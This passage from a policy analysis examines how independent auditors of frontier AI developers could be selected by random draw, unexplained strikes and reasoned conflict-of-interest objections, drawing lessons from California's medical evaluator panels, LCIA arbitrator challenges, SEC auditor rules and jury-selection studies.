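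That last rule keeps doctors' skills current and means that few of them earn all their income from evaluations. It would be hard to copy for AI auditors. A surgeon can treat patients unconnected to the insurer in a disputed case, but much of the practical experience of building frontier models is available only at the few companies that need auditing.

When the worker has a lawyer, the procedure looks much like a small struck jury. Either side can ask for a list in a particular specialty, and a computer immediately draws three evaluators at random, taking into account how close their offices are to the worker's home. According to the California Department of Industrial Relations' *QME Panel Requests*, the Division leaves business partners off the same list where feasible. Each side then has ten days to strike one name, and the remaining doctor does the evaluation. A worker without a lawyer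 chooses one of the three.

If one side misses the deadline, the other may pick any doctor still on the list, as Sullivan on Comp's *QME Selection If a Party Fails to Timely Strike* explains. This gives both sides a strong reason to act on time, and is harsher than the English rule of 1696, under which the master struck names for an absent party.

The evaluator bills the insurer, or whoever else handles the employer's claims, under the state's fee schedule. The insurer therefore pays for a report that may go against it, but it cannot freely choose the doctor or negotiate the fee.

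The formula requires three names for one evaluator and one strike per side. The computer draws exactly three, so there are no spares. If the doctor left after the strikes has no appointment within 60 days, either side can ask for a replacement.

### What happened when evaluators ran short

Between the 2013–14 and 2017–18 fiscal years, the number of evaluators fell by 12 percent, from 3,157 to 2,782, while requests for lists rose by 37 percent, from 105,732 to 145,093. Requests per evaluator rose from about 33 to 52, and much more steeply in some specialties. The number of head and neck surgeons fell from 38 to 26, and requests for each rose from about 24 a year to 57.

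The California State Auditor found that requests for a replacement list because a doctor was unavailable rose from about 4,600 a year to nearly 19,000. Replacements for any reason, including late reports and conflicts of interest, made up 31 percent of all requests in the last year. When a case needed one replacement because a doctor was unavailable, the delay exceeded two months nearly half the time. Requests for replacements were three times as common among workers with lawyers as among those without, partly because the strikes left workers with lawyers only one doctor to call.

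The State Auditor recommended a list of five names. Each side would strike one, and the side that had not requested the list would choose from the remaining three, moving on to another if its first choice was unavailable. Suppose one evaluator in five is unavailable, which is roughly the ratio of replacements for unavailability to new requests in 2017–18. The procedure then fails 20 percent of the time if one name is left after the strikes, but less than 1 percent of the time if three are left and the doctors' availability is independent. In practice it is not independent, because a whole specialty can be busy at once, and longer lists do not increase the number of doctors.

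For AI auditors, the same change would cause a further problem, because one side could shop for an auditor again, though among only three names. An official could instead rank the three by lot and offer the work to each in turn until one accepts, which would keep the backups without letting anyone choose.

The Division told the State Auditor that no study or data analysis had shown a problem with access to evaluators. One of its officials pointed to research showing that the busiest tenth of evaluators received a high proportion of the draws, because some had up to ten offices. The State Auditor replied that evaluators with offices in fewer than six zip codes accounted for more than half of the replacements made because an evaluator was unavailable, so the busiest evaluators could not explain the whole problem.

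Multiple offices can easily make a fair draw lopsided, because a doctor with ten offices is near more workers and so comes up more often, without anyone tampering with the computer. The legislature capped the number of offices per doctor in 2012. Frank Neuhauser, a Berkeley researcher, found that the cap spread the draws more evenly, according to WorkCompCentral's *Number of QMEs Falls as Panel Requests Increase*. An AI auditor could gain the same advantage by registering several subsidiaries, so a register of auditors would need a similar cap.

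California also shows how a body that controls the register can put pressure on the people listed in it. The State Auditor found that the Division had refused to reappoint some doctors it suspected of overbilling, instead of bringing charges under its disciplinary rules. Those doctors could not work as evaluators until their cases ended, and the Division was slow to schedule hearings or never scheduled them. This gave the doctors a strong reason to settle, and the settlements required them to repay insurers.

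One of at least three lawsuits made the more serious allegation that some reappointment decisions had depended on whether insurers thought a doctor tended to favour workers or employers. The Division resolved the suits in 2018. Whether or not the claim was true, a list keeper who can quietly decline to renew an entry could do this, and the random draw does not prevent it. Removing an AI auditor from the register should therefore require a stated charge and a prompt hearing.

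The State Auditor also complained that the Division had not reviewed the quality of evaluators' reports since at least 2007, although the law requires continuous review. The Division also did not track which reports judges had rejected. As a result, it could not tell whether some of the doctors it kept putting into the draw were bad at the job.

### Higher fees and the latest figures

In 2019 evaluators were still charging rates from 2006. A basic evaluation cost $625, and the State Auditor calculated that inflation alone would have raised this to $812. The rates changed in April 2021. According to CWCI, an institute that studies the Californian system, the new schedule replaced the separate rates for basic, complex and extraordinary evaluations with one flat fee, plus $3 for every page of records beyond the first 200.

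The number of evaluators fell slightly from 2019 to 2020 and then grew in each of the four years under the new schedule. It reached 2,972 in 2024, up 16 percent from 2,561 in 2019. Better pay probably helped, although the end of the pandemic may also have contributed. Requests grew by 17 percent over the same five years, to 178,010, so there were just under 60 requests per evaluator in both 2019 and 2024.

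The average covers large differences between specialties. Requests per spine specialist fell from 27 to 13. The number of psychologists fell from 440 to 403 despite the higher fees, and both psychology and psychiatry had more requests per evaluator than before.

*Access to Care and Medical Delivery in California Workers' Compensation* (Dworsky, 2026) summarizes more recent research that the state commissioned from RAND. The number of evaluators has risen slightly, but mostly in cities. Spending on evaluations rose significantly after the new schedule and is now levelling off. The schedule has no automatic increase for inflation, which evaluators in RAND's focus groups requested more often than any other change. Texas has such an increase, and RAND found that people there considered it important for attracting and keeping evaluators.

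Some specialties have disappeared from the draw. In 2012–14 the Division issued an average of 283 lists a year in oncology and 255 in infectious disease. From 2016 to 2024 it issued none in either. One likely reason is that the California Department of Industrial Relations' *QME Panel Selection* rule requires at least five active evaluators in a specialty before the computer can draw three. If there are fewer, the Division asks for a different specialty. A worker whose claim concerns cancer may then have to see a doctor from another field.

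Opinions differ on whether waits have improved. Dworsky reports that lists now arrive faster after a request, though gaps remain, especially for later requests in the same case. *Qualified Medical Examiner (QME) Prosses Regulations* (Rosenberg and others, 2026) includes comments from May 2026 in which the association of workers' lawyers wrote that waits were "at an all-time high", and two psychiatrists said that appointments in their field often took more than 60 days. Both accounts may be right, since a list can arrive quickly while the doctors on it are booked for months. The lawyers and psychiatrists were also opposing proposals by the Division, so they may have had a reason to emphasize long waits.

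California's difficulty is volume, with about 60 requests a year for each evaluator. AI auditing won't face numbers that large soon. Five developers and 12 auditors would mean less than one audit per auditor, though a thorough AI audit could occupy a team for months, while a medical evaluation involves an examination and a report due within 30 days. California can usually find three doctors with no connection to the case, but AI auditing would run out of eligible auditors long before it reached California's workload.

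### Who chooses the specialty

California's draw is random only within a specialty, and the side that requests the list names the specialty. The statute (Counsel Stack, *California § 4062.2*) lets either side request the list from the first working day at least ten days after it has asked for an evaluation or objected to a doctor's finding. Any later request in the same claim counts as a duplicate, so the side that files first has an advantage.

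Under the rules, a request that arrives after 5 p.m. or before dawn counts as arriving at 8 a.m. on the next working day, so two requests can tie. In *Portner v. Costco*, the two sides made simultaneous requests for different specialties and received two different lists, according to LexisNexis (2020).

An appeals board has held that the specialty need not match the treating doctor's, as a LexisNexis (2015) commentary explains. A side that objects to the specialty can ask the Division's Medical Director to find it "medically or otherwise inappropriate", and can appeal the decision to a judge under the rule in Justia's *QME Panel Selection Disputes in Represented Cases* (2024). The 2020 commentary cites anecdotal reports of long waits for the Medical Director's decision.

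*To Litigate or Not*, an article on these disputes, calls the use of chiropractors one of the most hotly litigated questions. Lawyers presumably spend money on this because they expect some specialties to be more favorable to their clients than others. A practitioner writing for JD Supra describes "panel 'wars'" and concludes that the system has probably reduced the number of evaluators per case but not necessarily the amount of litigation.

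AI audits would be open to the same manoeuvre. Suppose a developer has excellent computer security but weak evidence that its models do not deceive their users. It would prefer a draw from the security specialists, and could justify this by citing a recent attempt to steal a model. Even if every auditor on the list were strict and free of conflicts, the audit would miss the main problem. Choosing the auditor's field would let the developer keep much of the power that the ballot was meant to remove.

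One remedy is to give the decision to the keeper of the register, under a rule published before anyone applies. The rule might require expertise in every type of risk that the developer's safety framework covers, so that the developer could not leave one out at the time of the audit. There would still need to be an appeal, because new risks will not always fit the categories, but it should have a short deadline. Otherwise a developer could delay an unwelcome audit by arguing about which experts should do it.

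Another option is to draw a specialist from each field. Brundage and colleagues suggest six endorsements. If each side had one strike in each field and objections removed half the names, every field would need six names, or 36 in total for a single developer. Some fields probably do not have six independent organisations, and under California's minimum of five they might drop out of the draw, as oncology did.

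Drawing only a lead auditor and letting it hire the specialists would require fewer candidates, six on the same assumptions. The FRONTIER Act would allow a licensed organisation to subcontract parts of an assessment if it stayed responsible for the whole and its subcontractors met the same conflict-of-interest rules. The developer would then have no say over the specialists either. The lead would need to be barred from hiring an organisation that one side had just struck, or the strike would achieve little. Where only one or two organisations can do a particular kind of test, such as testing for deception, every lead would have to hire them, so the same few people would run that test on every developer's models.

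## Objections for incapacity and conflict of interest

Some auditors drawn by ballot will have ties to the developer or lack a skill the audit needs. The English procedure dealt with unfit men by letting either side object for incapacity. The objecting side had to prove its reason, so it could not use this objection to remove a man merely because it feared his verdict.

### A reason, evidence and a neutral decision

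The best-documented modern version is in commercial arbitration, where companies take a dispute to private judges, called arbitrators, instead of a court. At the London Court of International Arbitration (LCIA), a party that wants an arbitrator removed must send written reasons within 14 days of the tribunal's formation, or of learning the facts it relies on. According to *LCIA Approach to Challenges to Arbitrators* (Van Haersolte-van Hof, Greenway and Cho, 2019), the LCIA then appoints one or more people to decide, unless the arbitrator resigns or the other parties agree to the removal. It avoids appointing anyone who helped to choose the arbitrator. The people appointed read submissions from both sides and from the arbitrator, then give a decision with reasons.

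On the same principle, the body that keeps the register of AI auditors should not rule on objections, because it would be reviewing its own decision to admit the auditor. A retired judge with a technical adviser could rule on them instead.

Under the International Bar Association's *IBA Guidelines on Conflicts of Interest in International Arbitration* (2024), an objection to an arbitrator can succeed without proof of actual bias. The objector need only show that a reasonable outsider who knew the facts would think something other than the merits of the case was likely to influence the arbitrator. Chief Justice Abbott's 1821 test for a biased juror was far harder to meet. The guidelines also require arbitrators to disclose anything that might raise doubts in the parties' eyes, so the objector does not have to find all the evidence alone.

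### Grounds for objecting to an AI auditor

The International Bar Association sorts common situations involving arbitrators into red, orange and green lists. Those on the red list are conflicts of interest, and the most serious disqualify an arbitrator even if the parties consent, while the parties can expressly accept the others. An arbitrator must disclose anything on the orange list, and a party that does not object within 30 days loses the right to do so. Situations on the green list need no disclosure.

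The SEC (2021), the US securities regulator, mostly uses outright bans to prevent conflicts of interest among accountants who audit listed companies. The bans rest on a general test, much like the arbitrators', of whether a reasonable investor who knew the facts would think the accountant capable of impartial judgement.

| Ground | Example for an AI auditor | US financial auditors | International arbitrators |
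|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | The lead auditor owns shares in the developer, or in a rival | No direct investment by the firm or by people close to the audit | Red if the company is private or the interest is significant; green if the company is listed and the holding trivial |
| Recent employment | A team member left the developer eight months ago | No part in auditing any period when the person worked for the client | Orange |
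| Funding | Half the auditor's budget comes from a major investor in the developer | The client may not invest in the audit firm | An investor with control, or a direct stake in the result, may count as the party itself |
| Consulting | The auditor designed the developer's safety tests | No work that the firm would later have to audit | Red if current; orange if recent and unrelated |
| Public prejudgment | The auditor has publicly called this developer's safety framework a sham | General test only | Orange if about the case itself; green if a general opinion |

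Neither set of rules lists owning shares in a competitor as a conflict of interest, perhaps because an accountant or arbitrator can seldom do much to help a company's rivals. But an unfavorable report from an AI auditor that delays a developer's model may send customers to its competitors, so the developer should be able to object to an auditor who owns shares in one.

Funding is a harder case, because a ban on all money from developers would make every auditor ineligible after its first paid job. Brundage and colleagues note that other fields often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10 or 15 percent of a firm's annual fees. They doubt AI auditors could stay below that share. An auditor whose only clients were five developers paying equal amounts would get 20 percent of its fees from each.

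In 2009 the LCIA removed an arbitrator from an insurance case because of such ties, despite the small size of the market. He was then representing one of the insurers involved, and the insurers' lawyers had supplied 11 percent of his instructions over five years. He had explained that London insurance was so closely knit that he would no doubt go on acting both for and against those insurers.

For objections of prejudgment, the distinction between a general opinion and a view of the particular case suits AI auditors well. If a developer could disqualify everyone who had said that the industry was moving too fast, the list would consist largely of the industry's supporters. An auditor's earlier findings need separate treatment. The LCIA once removed an arbitrator who, as a lawyer in an earlier case, had satisfied himself that there was evidence of fraud by one of the parties. But it has repeatedly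 refused to remove arbitrators only because they had already ruled on similar issues as arbitrators. Similarly, a developer should not be able to remove an auditor for having found violations last year, because the auditor was doing its job.

Two further grounds for objection, lack of skill and lack of security clearance, concern an auditor's fitness more than its loyalty. Auditors should already have passed a test of general competence to join the register, so a developer objecting to an auditor's skill would have to name a specific gap, such as having nobody on the team who can test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. A developer with secret government work could exclude nearly every auditor by objecting that they lack the clearance to see part of the evidence. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only some members of a team, on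 the developer's premises. The objection should fail if one member can get clearance in time.

### How often challenges succeed

The LCIA has published 84 decisions on challenges to arbitrators, made between 1996 and 2022. It upheld 14 of the challenges in full and one in part, or roughly one in six. The rate fell to two out of 24 in the latest batch, which covers July 2017 to the end of 2022.

*Judging the Judges* (Kalish and Grubenko, 2026) gives a lower figure for those years, two successes out of 39, because it counts every challenge a party filed. But six of the 39 ended in resignations or withdrawals, according to Clifford Chance's *LCIA Publishes Third Set of Arbitrator Challenge Decisions* (2024). An arbitrator who resigns gives the challenger what it wanted, so two may be an undercount.

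These rates also leave out objections that parties make before an appointment. Every candidate first completes a declaration, and the LCIA drops anyone with a serious conflict. If it is less sure about a conflict, it usually gives the parties three working days to object with reasons. The LCIA (2024) credits this screening with keeping later challenges rare. Mondaq's *LCIA publishes its casework report for 2022* records that 2022 was the first year in over 25 years in which nobody filed a challenge under the LCIA's own rules.

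The LCIA has an interest in praising its own screening procedure, but the grounds on which parties challenge arbitrators support that praise. Under its rules, most challenges concern an arbitrator's rulings during the case. Under a set of United Nations rules that let the parties appoint arbitrators without this screening, most challenges concern the arbitrator's relationships.

Objections to newly drawn AI auditors would come at the screening stage, when people with obvious conflicts are still on the list, so they would probably succeed much more often than one time in six. The arbitration figures are therefore no guide to the share of drawn names that objections would remove, and the estimate of half is still a guess.

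The successful challenges are a better guide to which ties matter. In one, the arbitrator had worked for a party for more than 20 years. He had been financially independent of it for about 15 years, but the LCIA thought that loyalty could continue after financial dependence ended. He also had three research projects under way with the in-house lawyer representing that party. An AI auditor who still wrote papers with former colleagues at the developer would be in a similar position.

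In another case the arbitrator taught at a state university. One party's chairman sat on the university's board, and the university had a cooperation agreement with the company. The LCIA upheld that challenge too. The decision matters if universities are to supply AI auditors, because a developer may be funding a colleague's laboratory.

Objections based on more distant links usually fail. The LCIA kept an arbitrator who had briefly supervised work for a party several years earlier, while at a previous law firm, and had no ties with that party afterwards.

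### Few experts have no ties

Such standards are hard to apply to AI because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, many experts on frontier AI own shares in the companies that build it. Excluding them all could leave too few auditors, but admitting them freely would create obvious conflicts of interest. As a compromise, Brundage and colleagues propose that the lead auditor should hold no direct shares in the audited developer, and that everyone else on the audit should disclose any they hold.

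The number of organisations that can serve depends heavily on whose shareholdings disqualify them. Suppose the register lists 12 organisations with 50 staff each, and each staff member has a 5 percent chance of owning shares in a particular developer, independently of colleagues. If nobody in an organisation may hold shares, its chance of qualifying is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 percent, so on average fewer than one of the 12 could serve. If the ban covers only a ten-person audit team, about seven could. If it covers only the lead auditor, more than 11 could.

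These numbers are invented, and real holdings probably cluster in organisations founded by a developer's former employees, which would leave more of the others without any. But if the chance were 20 percent instead of 5, even the ban on team members would leave only one or two eligible organisations. A law should not fix the rule until somebody has surveyed what auditors own.

Disclosure is the least burdensome option and excludes nobody. It has to come before the selection, and it should be required of the developer as well as the auditor. The International Bar Association requires parties to report their own relationships with an arbitrator. A developer has records of its shareholders and former staff, but little reason to volunteer that an auditor on the list owns its shares. But disclosure does not remove the temptation, and a reader who learns that three of ten team members hold shares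 cannot tell how much to discount their report.

Selling the shares removes the temptation. The SEC lets an accounting firm take on a new client if the people concerned sell before the firm signs the contract or starts work, whichever comes first. It also ignores small stakes in diversified funds, which is sensible because an ordinary pension could otherwise disqualify someone. But Brundage and colleagues note that many frontier developers are private companies, whose former employees cannot easily sell at short notice. Selling can also be expensive. Someone who expects $1 million of shares to double would give up $1 million in expected gains to work on an audit that might pay a small fraction of that.

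**Screening individuals** keeps a firm eligible when only some of its people have conflicts. The SEC's ban on holding shares covers the audit team, its superiors, partners in the lead auditor's office, and senior staff who have done ten or more hours of other work for the client. Others in the firm may hold small stakes. Screening works for a firm with thousands of staff in many cities. METR has perhaps 50 people at most, which makes it hard to keep anyone with a conflict away from the audit.

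Arbitration has sometimes been stricter. The LCIA removed an arbitrator because a partner in his firm's Dubai office was acting for one of the parties in an unrelated matter.

Cooling-off periods apply to auditors who go to work for a client. If a member of an audit team takes a senior financial post at the client within about a year, the SEC treats the whole audit firm as no longer independent. The client then has to find another auditor, which gives it a reason not to make the offer. California's new law restricts only the individual auditor, and only during the audit.

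The SEC sets no fixed wait for people who move from a client to its auditor, but they may not help audit any period in which they worked for the client. Under the same rule, someone who left an AI developer in June 2027 could join its audit for 2028, when a model that person helped train might still be in use. It would be better to bar former employees from auditing the models and policies they worked on for as long as the developer uses them.

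Any bar on recent employees excludes the people with the most current knowledge of the developer. Brundage and colleagues would let them work as subcontractors on a narrow technical task. They admit that a subcontractor could then do all the real work while the lead auditor led in name only, and suggest that requiring the lead to sign the findings would help.

Other fields have relaxed their rules for small markets. Accounting firms must normally replace the partner in charge of an audit after five years, but the SEC exempts firms with fewer than ten partners and fewer than five listed clients if the accounting oversight board reviews those audits at least every three years. AI auditing could similarly have looser rules on past employment in return for closer inspection of the work. The FRONTIER Act leaves room for this because, although the lead assessor would have to certify that the organisation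 was free from conflicts of interest, regulations would define what counts as one.

### Objections made to delay or to remove a feared auditor

In arbitration the respondent, the party facing the claim, often gains from delay. Respondents brought 39 of the 56 challenges in the LCIA's *Challenge Decision Database*, which covers 2010 to 2022. In the latest batch they also brought all eight challenges to entire tribunals. Kalish and Grubenko suspect that some respondents wanted to slow the case or push the claimant into settling, though they consider the difference between the parties too small to prove it. Respondents' challenges also did not do much worse than claimants'. Respondents won five of their 39 outright and one in part, while claimants won three of 17. A developer that can keep selling its models until the audit starts would have a similar reason to delay.

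Deadlines are the simplest way to limit delay from objections. The LCIA (2018) reported that its decision-makers took 27 days on average once appointed, and fewer than 14 in over half of cases. In the later batch, most challenges took two or three months from the first notice, and the longest took nine. A developer that objected to six auditors one after another, at 27 days each, would cause more than five months of delay. If all objections were due on the same day and one person decided them together, the delay would be about one month. The LCIA also forbids parties from holding back grounds for later, and the International Bar Association presumes that a party knew whatever a reasonable enquiry would have revealed.

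The LCIA now recommends that its decision-makers settle at once who pays for a challenge, but these costs would do little to deter an AI developer with billions in revenue. Taking away one of its strikes for each frivolous objection would probably deter it more.

A short list of grounds makes it harder to remove an auditor for being strict. In half of the LCIA's decisions on challenges from 2010 to 2017, the challenger cited an unwelcome procedural ruling as evidence of bias. Developers would presumably cite an auditor's previous reports in the same way, so the rules could explicitly exclude harsh findings and demanding methods as grounds for objection.

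However, a closed list would miss unusual ties. The LCIA once removed two arbitrators over their links to a law firm that was not a party but was central to the respondent's fraud allegations. One of them had been a consultant to that firm for about eight years, had organised events with it, and belonged to a firm that exchanged staff with it. No single item on a list would have covered all these ties. A general test, with a list of examples, would cover them, though it would lead to more argument.

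### Compared with unexplained strikes

A proved objection has two advantages over a strike. It cannot remove an auditor merely for being strict, and a side can remove any number of auditors this way. If four of six drawn auditors had ties to the developer, a side with one strike could remove only one, but it could object to all four. Publishing the reasons for each decision also lets outsiders check it and helps auditors learn which ties to avoid.

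An objection only works if someone can prove the grounds for it. An auditor who hopes for a job at the developer next year, or who has always given companies the benefit of the doubt, may have nothing to disclose. The International Bar Association puts close friendship with a party's managers on its orange list of things an arbitrator should disclose, but the other side may never hear of it.

Objections can also make the list worse if only the developer makes them. Suppose two of six drawn auditors own shares in the developer, two own shares in a rival, and two have no ties. The developer would object to the rival's shareholders but not to its own. If the panel upheld those objections without replacing the names, half of the remaining auditors would own shares in the developer, up from a third. The panel should therefore check every disclosure, whether or not anyone objects.

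## Strikes without reasons and who remains after them

Unlike an objection for incapacity, a strike needs no proof. The party striking opposite the developer could therefore strike an auditor known for going easy on its clients, even if that auditor has no provable ties. The developer could just as easily strike an auditor it fears.

What remains after the strikes depends on how much each side knows and wants. The simplest case is an opposing striker who wants a strict audit as much as the developer wants a lenient one, when both know the auditors equally well. (A side that knew less would waste some of its strikes.)

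### The middle name on the list

Suppose the ballot produces seven auditors, and both sides rank them the same way from 1 (most lenient) to 7 (strictest). Each side has three strikes. The developer strikes 5, 6 and 7, the opposing striker strikes 1, 2 and 3, and auditor 4 does the audit. The order of striking makes no difference, because neither side wants to strike a name that the other would strike.

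The same thing happens on longer and shorter lists. If the ballot draws 2*s* + 1 names and each side has *s* strikes, the median candidate on the list gets the job.

To see how much this changes, put strictness on a scale from 0 to 1 and suppose that the auditors on a large register spread evenly along it. The median of 2*s* + 1 random draws then follows a beta distribution with both parameters equal to *s* + 1. Its mean is 0.5, the same as for a single random draw, and its variance is

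(*s* + 1)² / ((2*s* + 2)²(2*s* + 3)) = 1 / (4(2*s* + 3)).

| Strikes a side | Names on the list | Average strictness | Standard deviation | Chance of an auditor from the most lenient tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.29 | 10% |
| 1 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.22 | 2.8% |
| 2 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.9% |
| 3 | 7 | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.3% |

Strikes make very lenient and very strict audits less likely by the same amount, but they do not make the average audit any stricter. The first strike cuts the chance of an extremely lenient auditor by more than seven percentage points, while the second and third together cut it by about two and a half. Each extra strike per side requires two more eligible names, which are scarce, so one strike per side looks like much the best choice.

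Suppose 12 auditors are eligible and the ballot draws three. A plain lottery among the 12 would give each an 8.3 percent chance of the job. If each side has one strike, the strictest and the most lenient auditors have no chance, because one side or the other strikes them whenever they are drawn. The second strictest has a 4.5 percent chance, and each of the two in the middle has 13.6 percent. Auditors at either end therefore have a reason to move towards the middle. *Does Information about Arbitrators' Win/Loss Ratios Improve Their Accuracy?* (2023) analyses a related problem for arbitrators whom both parties can veto.

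### Strikes on a biased register

Suppose the auditors on the register range in strictness only from 0 to 0.6, because stricter ones failed the entry test, never applied or went to work for developers. The chosen auditor's expected strictness is then 0.3, whether each side has no strikes, one or three.

Strikes can even make matters worse. On this register, a single random draw has a one in six chance (about 17 percent) of producing an auditor above 0.5, the average on the fair register. When each side strikes three of seven names, the remaining auditor is above 0.5 only if at least four of the seven are, and the chance of that is about 2 percent. The developer strikes the few strict auditors on the list, while the opposing striker uses its strikes on the worst ones.

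To control the result of a list of 2*s* + 1 names, somebody needs to control only *s* + 1 of them. Strikes therefore protect against a few planted names but not against a majority. This arithmetic is behind Bentham's complaint about packed juries.

### Skill as well as strictness

Auditors also differ in skill. A weak auditor misses faults that a lenient one would find and play down. A developer with something to hide would accept either, and would most want to strike an auditor that is both skilled and strict.

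The opposing striker then has to use the same strikes to remove two kinds of auditor. Suppose that one auditor in five is weak and, independently, one in five is lenient. Then 36 percent (1 − 0.8 × 0.8) are weak, lenient or both, and so unsuitable. With three names and one strike per side, an unsuitable auditor gets the job whenever at least two of the three are unsuitable, which happens 30 percent of the time. An entry test that kept out all the weak auditors would reduce this to 10 percent. Without the test, even seven names and three strikes per side would reduce it only to 22 percent.

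A developer with little to hide may dislike weak auditors too, since they waste its engineers' time and raise false alarms. When both sides dislike weak auditors, the outcome can be worse, because each may rely on the other to strike them. Suppose a list has one strict auditor, one lenient auditor and one incompetent auditor whom both sides like least. Each side strikes one name in secret. If both strike the incompetent auditor, a coin toss decides between the other two. But if the developer expects its opponent to strike the incompetent auditor, it does better to strike the strict one and get the lenient one for certain. The opponent can reason the same way and strike the lenient one. If both do this, the incompetent auditor gets the job, which is the worst result for both.

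Striking in turn prevents this but favors whoever goes first. If the developer goes first, it strikes the strict auditor, and its opponent has to use its strike on the incompetent one. If the opponent goes first, the strict auditor survives. So the order of striking matters once the two sides agree about anything, and a coin toss should decide who goes first.

### How people behave when they strike

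In 1986, the economists David Bloom and Christopher Cavanagh studied whether real parties play such games, using records from New Jersey, where a state commission appointed arbitrators for disputes between public employers and unions. Each side received the same seven names, vetoed three and ranked the other four. The commission appointed the arbitrator with the best combined rank among those neither side had vetoed. The two sides' rankings partly overlapped, so their interests were not completely opposed. Employers ranked economists higher than unions did.

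Bloom and Cavanagh also tested whether the parties ranked sincerely. They assumed that even a strategic party would put its real favourite first, so they estimated preferences from first choices alone and compared these with estimates from the full rankings. The two sets of estimates were similar, so they concluded that there was no evidence of strategic ranking.

de Clippel, Eliaz and Knight, in *On the Selection of Arbitrators* (2014), object that a scheming party may well not put its favourite first. If the employer expects the union to veto the arbitrator it likes best, ranking that arbitrator first wastes the top place. They looked at later New Jersey cases, from 1985 to 1996, and found 249 occasions on which the same employer had the same two arbitrators on its list in two separate disputes, with neither of them serving in between. In about a third, the employer reversed their order.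 This is suggestive, but an employer might have heard something new about one of the arbitrators, or have wanted a different person for a dispute about pensions than for one about overtime.

Their laboratory experiment gives better evidence because the researchers set the preferences themselves. They recruited 158 New York University undergraduates and paired them at random, with new partners in each of 40 rounds. Each pair had to settle on one of five options, worth between nothing and $1 to each player. The players' rankings of the options changed every ten rounds, giving four pairs of rankings that ranged from completely opposed to partly shared.

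Seventy of the students used the New Jersey method, which de Clippel and colleagues call veto-rank. Each player secretly vetoed two options and ranked the other three. The other 88 students used shortlisting, in which one player picked three of the five options and the other chose one of those three. Shortlisting is therefore equivalent to a struck list in which one player strikes two of the five options and then the other strikes two of the remaining three.

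In the table, a result counts as poor if another option would have been better for both players, or if either player got something worse than its middle choice.

| The two players' rankings | Truthful players, veto-rank | Poor results, veto-rank | Poor results, shortlisting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completely opposed | 50% | 27% | 18% |
| Opposed only over the top two | 43% | 9% | 3% |
| Opposed over the top three, with the same second choice | 31% | 12% | 11% |
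| Mixed | 26% | 21% | 10% |

At most half the players vetoed and ranked truthfully, and the others mostly seemed to be reasoning about their opponent instead of choosing at random. When the rankings were completely opposed, only the middle option passed the test, as with the seven auditors. Veto-rank failed to produce it 41 percent of the time when those rankings came at the start of the session and 11 percent when they came at the end, so people can learn to strike well. Practice did not help in the other three cases. There, as with the incompetent auditor, two players who each vetoed the other's favourite could end up with something neither wanted. de Clippel and colleagues also proved that no method in which both sides choose at once can rule out poor results for every pair of rankings.

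Shortlisting did better, but it raised the players' combined earnings by only 2 to 3 percent in the three cases where earnings could vary, and in one of those the difference could easily have been chance. When the players shared a second choice, shortlisting barely beat veto-rank, because some second players deliberately chose an option that was bad for both players if the first player left this obvious compromise off the shortlist, apparently as punishment. About 42 percent of first players included the compromise.

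The players were undergraduates competing for a dollar, not lawyers choosing an auditor for a trillion-dollar company, and they knew exactly what their opponents wanted. But the result supports the modest conclusion that taking turns to strike openly is safer than striking secretly and at the same time whenever the two sides share some interests.

### A full list or one name at a time

With a struck jury, both sides see every name before they strike any. Many American courts instead bring jurors forward one at a time or in small groups, and the lawyers must accept or strike each one without knowing who comes next.

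That turns striking into a gamble. Steven Brams and Morton Davis worked out the best strategy in *Optimal Jury Selection* (1978). In their model, each possible juror has a probability of voting to convict. The defence should strike anyone whose probability is above one threshold, and the prosecution anyone below a second, lower threshold. Both thresholds depend on how many seats are left to fill and how many strikes each side still has.

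In an audit with one strike a side, the developer should strike the first auditor only if its strictness is above 0.625 on the even scale from 0 to 1. It should accept an auditor at 0.6, although that is stricter than average, because striking would leave its opponent with the only remaining strike. By the same reasoning, the opponent should strike the first auditor only if its strictness is below 0.375. If both play this way, the chance of ending up with an auditor from the most lenient tenth is 7.5 percent, not much better than the 10 percent of a plain lottery and far worse than the 2.8 percent from striking a full list of three.

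Two years before the full model appeared, Brams and Davis (1976) argued in *To Challenge or Not to Challenge* that lawyers should think about whom to strike, not when. They suggested that only the struck jury was constitutional, because it left no mathematical advantage to calculate. American courts still use both methods.

Moro and Van der Linden (2021), in *Exclusion of Extreme Jurors and Minority Representation*, simulated striking jurors one at a time and striking them from a full list, with 12 jurors, six strikes a side and 50,000 selections for each set of assumptions. They defined extreme jurors as the tenth of the population least likely to convict. Juries picked at random included at least one extreme juror more than 70 percent of the time. The figure fell to 27 to 29 percent when the sides struck jurors one at a time, and to under 1 percent when they struck from a full list.

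Striking from a full list left fewer juries with minority members than bringing jurors up one at a time. Moro and Van der Linden modelled a minority that made up 10 percent of the population and was less inclined to convict. When the two groups' views were far apart, only 2.3 percent of juries struck from a full list had at least one minority member, compared with 17.1 percent when jurors came up one at a time and over 70 percent in a random draw. When the groups' views mostly overlapped, the method made little difference, with 64.5 percent for the full list, 66.5 percent for one at a time and 71.9 percent for a random draw. Some American judges prefer to bring jurors up one at a time because a lawyer who cannot see the next juror finds it harder to remove a whole group.

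More strikes made both effects stronger. But in one simulated population, for every number of strikes from two to 18 used on jurors presented one at a time, a smaller number used on a full list left fewer extremes and more minority jurors. A legislature that wanted both results could therefore show the lawyers the whole list and give them fewer strikes.

Among auditors, a minority would be those who belong to a small school of thought or use an unusual method. Suppose two of the 12 auditors on a register think ordinary testing reveals little and insist on examining a model's inner workings. If developers consider them the strictest on the register, one will never serve and the other rarely will, even if their method would catch faults that the other ten miss. An auditing system probably needs such auditors more than a jury needs extreme jurors, because an audit is meant to discover something.

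A full list has another drawback if several auditors serve together. Moro and Van der Linden extend a result by Francis Flanagan, who found that striking makes lopsided juries more common than random selection does. Those who remain come from the middle of the drawn list, so if the list leans one way, they tend to lean the same way. Suppose the ballot draws five auditors, each side strikes one, and the remaining three do the audit. The chance that all three are more lenient than the register's median is about 19 percent, compared with 12.5 percent for three auditors picked at random.

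### Why England abolished strikes without reasons

Lawyers call a strike without reasons a peremptory challenge. The special jury had its own system of strikes, but defendants in ordinary English criminal trials could also remove jurors this way. Parliament cut the number of challenges allowed from 25 to 12 in 1925, to seven in 1949 and to three in 1977, according to the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Jury Empanelment* (2014), an Australian review. The Criminal Justice Act 1988 abolished the right with effect from 5 January 1989.

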